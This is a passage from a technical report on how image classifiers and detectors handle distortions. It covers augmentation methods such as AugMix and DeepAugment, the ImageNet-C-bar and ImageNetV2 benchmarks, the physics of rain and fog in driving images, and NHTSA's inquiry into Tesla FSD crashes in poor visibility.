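Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use nine operations. Some move the image around, such as rotating or shifting it. Others change its colours, such as posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarising (inverting the brightest pixels). For each training photograph x, the program does the following:

1. It picks one to three operations at random and applies them one after another, usually at random strengths. This is a chain. It makes three chains, each starting from x, which give the images x₁, x₂ and x₃.
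2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the three images with them.
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original.

The result is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

If a pixel has the value 0.6 in the photograph and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 after the three chains, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 0.49. With m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.49 ≈ 0.53. Long chains can make a photograph unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original while still allowing a great variety of images.

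AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph, and the network computes label probabilities p for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. The loss is then

−log p(y) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂),

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. With M as their average,

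JS = ⅓ · [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], where KL(p‖M) = Σ p(c) · log(p(c)/M(c)),

summed over the categories c. If a network with two categories gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original, 90% on one altered version and 30% on the other, JS is about 0.19. If all three agree, it is zero. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the altered images teach the network to be consistent and the original teaches it the answer.

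Hendrycks and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a wide version of ResNet, a network often used for small images.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, without the consistency loss | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Random chains alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement. Adding Mixup to the full method raised its error to 13.3%.

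### DeepAugment and the scores on ImageNet-C

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment. This method passes each training photograph through a network that outputs another image, and alters that network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears and textures. The researchers used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to enlarge them, and trained the classifier on both sets of outputs together with the clean photographs.

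| ResNet-50 training | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 |
| Both | 24.2 | 53.6 |

The AugMix paper reports a fall from 80.6 to 68.4. Its ordinary ResNet-50 started from a worse score, but the gain is about the same size.

AugMix and DeepAugment help with different distortions, which is probably why they work so well together. AugMix lowered the corruption error by 19 points for motion blur and 16 for zoom blur, but by only 1 for fog. DeepAugment lowered it by 31 points for Gaussian noise and 29 for pixelation, but by only 4 for zoom blur. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, the combination lowered mCE from 66.7 to 44.5, compared with 51.7 for the version pretrained on Instagram photographs.

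### Measuring the distance between an augmentation and a distortion

AugMix may improve performance on motion blur so much because averaging several shifted copies of a photograph produces something that looks a lot like motion blur, even without a blur operation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of images, using one type of operation per network. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better. Leaving the test distortions out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that the test measures robustness to new kinds of distortion.

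To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation t by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the list of numbers in that layer. The network had only standard training, so the measure doesn't depend on the augmentation under study. The distance between an augmentation method and a distortion is then

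d = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

where a runs over 100,000 random transformations from the method, and f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the distortion.

The minimum distance can differ from the distance to the average transformation. Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, the distortion sits at (0, 5), and an augmentation method produces transformations at (4, 0) and (0, 4) equally often. Their average, (2, 2), is 3.6 away from the distortion, but the nearest transformation is only 1 away. Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because a network needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

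They then trained a network on each of the 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations and compared distance with error on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 distortions, the rank correlation was above 0.6 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Solarising and impulse noise both create scattered bright pixels, so combinations that included solarising were closer to impulse noise, and they had lower errors on it.

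A further experiment by Mintun and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the test distortions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. Networks trained on only about 100 of the closest transformations beat ordinary AugMix by around one percentage point, while those trained on the most distant ones did about five points worse. Having some transformations similar to the test distortions evidently matters much more than having many.

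### Ten distortions unlike the first fifteen

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on distortions that resemble neither the training images nor the old benchmark. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new distortions from image filters and noise generators found online. They drew 100,000 random sets of ten, keeping only sets that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. For each distortion in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C distortion, then chose the ten types that added most to these distances. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

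The result is ImageNet-C-bar, written with a line over the C. Its distortions are a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, single waves, concentric waves, bright and dark sparkles, scattered dark pixels called blue noise, three cloudier kinds of noise, and an effect like looking through rippling water. The table shows how ResNet-50s performed on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. The last column divides each method's improvement over ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar by its improvement on ImageNet-C.

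| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of the lead kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
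| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |

Every method lost part of its lead. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were nearly tied on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on the new benchmark. AutoAugment kept the largest share of its lead, but that lead was only three points. The shares for adversarial noise and DeepAugment are less exact because those networks came from the original papers and had different training settings.

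Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that they considered robust mainly for reasons other than augmentation, and these did not consistently do worse on the new distortions, so the new distortions aren't simply harder. The error rate of a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs rose from 38.1% to 39.2%, while that of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. The transformer is a doubtful example, though, because its DeiT training recipe includes augmentation.

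The average still makes the best methods look more broadly effective than they are. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 34 points on blue noise, 31 on single waves and 15 on concentric waves. On the other seven distortions, the average gain was only two points, and on the checkerboard and one kind of sparkle the network did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no lead. A slightly different choice of distortions could have changed how the methods ranked.

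### Similar to the network or similar to people?

The experiments suggest that training on altered images mostly helps with distortions that affect a network's features in the same way as the alterations. Mintun and colleagues call this "perceptual similarity", though they measured it with a network rather than with people's ratings. It can differ from how similar the distortions look to a person. Frosted glass blur, for example, looks like a blur but shuffles nearby pixels. It is close to Patch Gaussian in the network's features, and training with Patch Gaussian lowers the error on it. This is consistent with Rusak and colleagues' finding that training on noise improved performance on glass blur.

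It may also explain why training on uniform noise did not help Geirhos and colleagues' networks classify images with salt-and-pepper noise, although the two noises look much alike to people. But neither team measured how far apart the two noises are in a network's features, so this is a guess.

Blue noise is an exception in the opposite direction. It looks like impulse noise to a person, but the measure places it far from everything in ImageNet-C, so it was included in the new benchmark. Every augmentation method reduced the error on it, by 8 to 34 points, so human judgement would have been a better guide than the measure. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the measure did not capture the resemblance because impulse noise contains bright pixels and blue noise contains dark ones.

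The measure also works poorly for some of the original distortions. The rank correlation was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. Distance also did not predict how well AutoAugment would do on fog. Brightness already varies so much between photographs that averaging over images may hide the effect of changing it.

Resemblance doesn't obviously explain the results for stylised images. These repainted photographs look unlike any distortion in either benchmark, yet they helped on ImageNet-C, and two thirds of that lead disappeared on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest spatial frequency as a reason. Stylising changes texture, which may help most against fine patterns, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those. The large gains on single and concentric waves are consistent with this. Resemblance in features is therefore a useful predictor of transfer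 but probably not its only cause.

Searching for harmful image changes, instead of drawing them at random, also gives uneven results. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) uses several image-to-image networks to generate training images, including the two from DeepAugment. With one of them, a U-Net, the classifier's error fell from 53.1% to 49.4% on weather distortions but rose from 76.0% to 85.3% on noise. With another, a VQ-VAE, error fell on noise but rose on weather distortions. Which distortions the classifier handles better seems to depend on the kinds of images the network generates.

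### Newer methods on several sets of distortions

*Suppress and Diversify* reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and other sets. Its method modifies the filters in the first stage of a network. Early in training, it compares their responses to clean and distorted images to find a version of the filters whose responses change little. It keeps the most stable half and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of that half, such as flipped ones. These filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network continues training.

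The next table gives mCE before and after adding the method. ImageNet-3DCC is a set of 12 distortions that account for a scene's three-dimensional structure.

| Network and training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 | 62.3 → 60.9 |
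| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 | 53.1 → 51.8 |

ConvNeXt gained equally on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, but this was unusual. Across the paper's 28 combinations of convolutional network and training setup on the full ImageNet, the method improved every ImageNet-C score. On ImageNet-C-bar, it improved 16 scores, left 2 unchanged and made 10 worse.

One likely reason is that the method uses contrast changes and noise to choose its filters, and both are also in ImageNet-C. The network doesn't train on those images, but the choice still favours filters that cope with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because choosing filters with other transformations also helped. Solarising, for instance, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.8%, while contrast and noise raised it to 34.9%.

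Most of the selection procedure may also be unnecessary. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, while Yang and colleagues reached 42.5% just by freezing the first layers early. But a ResNet-18 kept most of its gain when the selected filters kept learning, so freezing alone doesn't explain the result either. On street scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average change across six segmentation networks ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.8.

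In the same results, however, AugMix lowered mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar compared with ordinary training, so its lead didn't shrink on ImageNet-C-bar. This version trained for only half as long as the original and gained much less on ImageNet-C. The part of AugMix's benefit that is specific to ImageNet-C may appear only with longer training, but nobody has tested this directly.

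*BIRD* transfers robustness from a teacher network to a student that trains only on clean images. Both networks process the same clean images, and each represents some pairs in a batch as more alike than others. The student's loss adds a penalty to its own task loss for differences between its pattern of similarities and the teacher's. Because the penalty compares only these patterns, the two networks can have different categories and sizes.

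With teachers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and students trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100, the students' accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. This closed 32.6% of the gap to a student trained directly on distorted images, twice as much as the next best method. With students trained on the harder TinyImageNet, the same teachers closed only 16.2% of the gap. These scores combine accuracy on clean images and on ImageNet-C's four extra distortions.

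The teachers trained on the main 15 distortions. Mintun and colleagues consider the other four too similar to those 15 to show whether robustness extends to unfamiliar distortions. BIRD's results are therefore good evidence that a student can inherit robustness without seeing a distorted image, but much weaker evidence that this robustness would hold up on a test like ImageNet-C-bar.

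## Rain, fog and snow in driving

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar apply one distortion at a time, usually to the whole photograph. Heavy rain distorts a car camera's images in several ways at once, and the strength of these distortions varies with distance and across the image.

### What rain does to a photograph

In the simple rain formula at the start of this report, (1 − a) · x + a · r, the opacity a is close to 1 along each streak. Real streaks are usually much fainter. A drop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it passes any point in about 0.3 milliseconds. If the camera's exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the drop covers a pixel for only 3% of that time, so a is about 0.03.

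Drops look bright because they bend light from a wide angle, including the sky, towards the camera. Take a streak of brightness r = 0.9 in front of a dark background of 0.3:

- exposure of 10 milliseconds: change = 0.03 × (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.02
- exposure of 1 millisecond: change = 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.18

The same rain can therefore be almost invisible at one exposure and obvious at another.

Distant drops are too small to show up as streaks. Together they form a pale veil, as fog does. The usual formula for the veil is

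I = t · J + (1 − t) · A, with t = exp(−β · d),

where J is an object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the veil, d is the distance in metres, and β says how quickly the air dims the view. With β = 0.02, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast, but one 100 metres away keeps only 14%. Distant cars are also the smallest in the image, so the veil does most damage to the objects that are already hardest to find. Because this is a loss of contrast, training on noise probably won't help with it and may do harm, as it did with fog in Yin and colleagues' tests.

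Drops on the lens or windscreen are too close to be in focus. Each one covers a large patch of the image with a blurred view of another part of the scene, and can stay for many frames until a wiper removes it. Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations showed that the harm varies greatly with the pattern of drops.

Knauthe, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency Distortion Robustness for SOTA Image Segmentation Tasks*, studied the effect of bent light on its own, with uneven window panes and hot air in mind rather than raindrops. They divided each image into a 10 × 10 grid and warped every cell differently, as a small random lens would. All the segmentation networks they tested became less accurate. As the warping increased, the number of categories the smallest network found per image rose from 10.97 to 11.81, although the images contained only 9.45 on average. DINOv2, which had far more pretraining,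 lost much less accuracy. Fine-tuning on warped images helped only marginally, whereas training on a distortion normally helps a great deal with that distortion.

Rain also makes the road reflective. The line of sight from a camera 1.4 metres above the ground meets the road 16 metres ahead at an angle of about 5°. At that angle, a smooth film of water reflects about 58% of the light that reaches it, compared with 2% for light from directly above. Upside-down reflections of headlights and parked cars can then appear where the lane markings should be.

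A program that simulates rain by drawing streaks on a clear photograph leaves out the haze rain creates, the drops on the glass and the reflections on wet surfaces. It also keeps the hard shadows of a sunny day. A network trained on such images may learn to ignore thin bright lines but still fail in real rain.

### Simulations that use physics and depth

Tremblay and colleagues (2020) rendered rain from a physical model of the drops instead of pasting streaks onto the image. Kar and colleagues (2022) used the depth of the scene in their 3D Common Corruptions, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance, which it does not do in ImageNet-C.

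Simulating scene depth in the distortions seems to make little difference to which ordinary classifier looks best. *Suppress and Diversify* reports scores on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, the ImageNet version of Kar and colleagues' distortions, for 11 combinations of network and training that don't use its own method. The small MobileNetV2 did worst and ConvNeXt did best. All 11 rank in the same order on both tests, apart from one tie on ImageNet-C.

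Depth may still matter on the road. An ImageNet photograph typically shows one object fairly close to the camera, while a street scene has cars anywhere from 5 metres to several hundred metres away. Also, most of the distortions in ImageNet-3DCC aren't weather effects.

### From classifying photographs to finding cars

Most of the evidence from driving concerns segmentation, which labels each pixel, or object detection, which draws a labelled box around each object. Networks for both tasks usually start from a network designed for classification, called the backbone, and add further layers (the "head") that turn its responses into pixel labels or boxes. If distortion easily disrupts the backbone, it should therefore also disrupt a detector built on it.

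In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors on images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C distortions at all five severities. They used the fairly simple photographs of PASCAL VOC, the more crowded ones of COCO and the street scenes of Cityscapes.

They scored detectors by average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by enough, measured as

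overlap = area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either.

They used a threshold of 50% for PASCAL VOC. For COCO and Cityscapes they averaged scores over thresholds from 50% to 95%, which is much stricter. To measure the share of performance each detector kept, they averaged its AP over the 75 combinations of distortion and severity, then divided by its AP on clean images.

The next table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone. "Both" means the detector was trained on the ordinary images and a stylised copy of each, made with the method Geirhos and colleagues used for Stylized-ImageNet.

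| Test images | Training images | AP, clean | AP, distorted | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9 |
| COCO | Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| COCO | Stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
| COCO | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |
| Cityscapes | Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
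| Cityscapes | Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5 |
| Cityscapes | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4 |

With ordinary training, the detector lost two thirds of its performance on the street scenes in Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that this dataset contains many small objects. COCO and Cityscapes are scored more strictly than PASCAL VOC, which may explain part of the gap between PASCAL VOC and the other two. It doesn't explain the gap between COCO and Cityscapes, because both use the same measure.

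The share kept on COCO, 50.2%, is close to the roughly 52% of its clean accuracy that a ResNet-50 classifier keeps on ImageNet-C. This could be a coincidence, since the two measures are quite different, but a comparison of detectors supports the idea that the backbone matters most. On COCO, Faster R-CNN with a large ResNeXt-101 backbone scored 41.3 on clean images and 23.4 on distorted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a more sophisticated head but used a ResNet-50 backbone, scored about the same on clean images (41.2) but only 20.7 on distorted ones. A more sophisticated head apparently can't recover the objects once the backbone's responses are badly damaged.

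Adding stylised images to the training data raised AP under distortion by 12% on COCO, 16% on PASCAL VOC and 41% on Cityscapes, and lowered AP on clean images by at most 1.7 points. Training only on stylised images made performance on clean images much worse, as it had for classifiers. Michaelis and colleagues also tried the less demanding option of using stylised images only to pretrain the backbone. On PASCAL VOC, this raised AP under distortion by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for stylising the detector's own training images.

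How much a distortion changed an image's pixels was a poor guide to how much it harmed detection. Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel a lot but preserve local structure, and the detector still performed fairly well on them. Impulse noise did much more damage, even though it alters few pixels. Across the distortions, detectors tended to keep slightly more of their performance when the pixels had changed more (a correlation of 0.45).

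### Simulated fog, real rain and real snow

Michaelis and colleagues then tested whether the same training helps in bad weather. They used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog at three strengths to the Cityscapes images, and BDD100k, a large set of real driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. For BDD100k, they trained detectors only on clear-weather images for the weather tests and only on daytime images for the night test.

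The "visibility" figures in the table are calculated from β as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/β.

| Condition | AP in clear or daytime images | AP in this condition | Share kept (%) | AP in this condition, with stylised images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, "rainy" | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99.3 | 28.0 |
| Real, "snowy" | 27.8 | 23.6 | 84.9 | 24.2 |
| Real, night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 71.7 | 22.5 |
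| Simulated fog, visibility 600 m | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83.0 | 32.2 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 300 m | 36.4 | 25.1 | 69.0 | 29.9 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 150 m | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51.4 | 26.2 |

Detectors appear to perform almost as well as usual on real images marked "rainy", but Michaelis and colleagues note that these images often show only a wet road. The result suggests that a detector can cope with wet roads, but provides very little evidence of how it would perform in a downpour.

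The rainy and clear images also show different streets and traffic. If the rainy images had fewer distant cars, for instance, they would be easier, which could hide some of the harm from the rain. Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem because every foggy image has an exact clear counterpart, but the fog is artificial.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark predicts performance in natural conditions. The direction of their results supports this, since adding stylised images helped in all six conditions and helped more in the harder ones. The sizes of the gains are less convincing, at 7.5 points in the thickest simulated fog but only 0.4 in real rain, 0.6 in real snow and 1.0 at night. Improvements that small could easily depend on the training run. The comparison also covers only one detector and one training method, too few to establish that better scores on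 simulated distortions generally mean better performance on the road.

ACDC, a collection of street scenes by Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), contains real images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. Each is paired with an image of the same place in clear conditions. Researchers can use these pairs to measure the effect of real weather while keeping the street the same, although the cars and pedestrians will still differ.

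In more recent work, gains on real street scenes in these four conditions are also smaller and less reliable than gains on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues (2026) froze or reset early layers, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) selected filters. Both methods improved scores on ImageNet-C, but on the street scenes some networks barely improved or got slightly worse. The methods are meant to make the first layers more stable, which should help with noise and blur. It isn't obvious that this would help with a reflection or a drop on the windscreen, because the first layers may respond correctly to contours that are in the wrong place.

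Real weather can be at least as hard for classifiers as simulated weather. Even Saikia and colleagues' more robust pair of networks misclassified more than one in six objects in real fog, although the objects had already been cropped from the scene.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

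On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

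On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and the inquiry had grown to cover about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) mentions six more recent, possibly related incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real. The upgrade is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

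NHTSA also narrowed its description of the alleged defect. In 2024, it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it was describing a failure to detect that vision had degraded and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

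On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would be much closer to a robustness benchmark than a list of crashes is. The letter also asks whether public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

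The inquiry is mainly about glare, fog and dust. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear itself, and a footnote gives ordinary rain as an example of what wipers may clear. Wipers remove drops from the glass, but not the veil of rain in the air or the reflections.

The analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

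### A classifier that checks the cameras

The degradation detection system must itself classify the current view as good enough or not. NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two versions of this software, how often each version was right or wrong, and where Tesla set the threshold for a warning.

The threshold matters because bad visibility is rare. Suppose vision is seriously degraded in 100 out of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It would produce 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases.

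NHTSA is examining such trade-offs. It asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the software miss more, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla began developing an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. That could be true if the glare only overwhelms the later processing of an image. But if the light saturates the sensor, different bright areas receive the same maximum value, and no software can tell them apart. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

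### What crash records can and can't show

The records are good evidence that FSD sometimes kept driving in conditions its cameras couldn't handle and that the driver got little or no warning, but they are much weaker evidence about how well the vision networks generally work in fog or glare.

NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes without knowing how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes some may be missing from the count.

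A crash can also have several causes. The network may not have detected the car ahead, or may have detected it, then lost track of it. The planning software may have responded badly, or the driver may have looked away. Sometimes it isn't clear whether the system was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this. They also had not established that poor visibility played a part.

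Confirming that the network failed to detect a car doesn't show whether the camera image contained enough information to find it. Dodge and Karam answered that question for noisy photographs by showing the same images to people. Investigators could do something similar with the crash video NHTSA has requested. If people could easily see the car, the network would be at fault. If they couldn't, a better network might not help much, and the case for another sensor such as radar would be stronger.

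Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA does not quote from it. Outsiders can check very little of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents Land Line found on the investigation's public page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

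## New photographs instead of simulated distortions: a study of 204 models

Training that helped a lot with simulated distortions helped much less on real street scenes, but those tests covered only a few networks. A broader test uses ordinary ImageNet classifiers and unaltered photographs to check whether networks that cope well with simulated noise and blur are also more accurate on photographs that differ from their training set in natural ways.

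### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind the original. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, and paid online workers to pick out those showing a given category. They kept ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories, choosing ones that workers had selected about as often as they had selected the original validation images.

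Every network did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, from 78.3% to 67.0% for ResNet-152, and from 82.9% to 72.2% for PNASNet, the most accurate network on the original images. With 10,000 photographs, chance shifts the measured accuracy by only about one point either way.

One suspect was overfitting to the old test images, since researchers had tuned their networks on them for years. In that case, recent networks should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. A straight line describes the results well:

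new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

For ResNet-152, this gives 66.7%, very close to the measured 67.0%.

The better explanation is that the new photographs are slightly harder. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original test set's on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most often selected photographs per category. All three new sets have correct labels, so choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

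A simple model shows how harder photographs could produce such a regular drop. Suppose that a network with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for noise. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Raising μ while σ stays the same lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every network. The measured drops are nearly equal, at 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.36 for PNASNet. A drop of this size lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points near 100% than near 50%, which is why the better networks seemed to lose less. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

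The size of the drop is less certain than its regularity. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a re-analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was put together and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for them.

### Measuring robustness against the line

If clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs this well, a method that makes networks robust should lift them above the line. Taori and colleagues looked for such methods by running 204 networks in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 networks with ordinary training, 86 with some measure meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. (These counts add up to only 194.)

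The simulated conditions included 20 kinds of distortion, adversarial perturbations and stylised images. There were seven natural tests:

- ImageNetV2
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions, from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds
- single frames from two collections of videos
- the same two collections, with an answer counted as wrong if the network failed on any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames
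- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified

For each natural test, Taori and colleagues fitted a baseline β to the ordinary networks alone. They converted every accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line to the converted values. β(x) is the accuracy the line predicts for a network with clean accuracy x. The fit had an r² of 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

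Effective robustness is the distance above or below this baseline:

ρ = accuracy on the new images − β(clean accuracy).

EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, classifies 88.3% of the original images correctly. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop is 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

A network can also have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 has ρ = 1.35 on ImageNetV2, but its clean accuracy is only 47.9%. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes a network's accuracy on the new images. A useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

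### Large gains under distortion, small gains on new photographs

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under distortion (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, four ImageNet-C distortions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
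| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.23 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1 | 64.8 | 1.54 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.09 |

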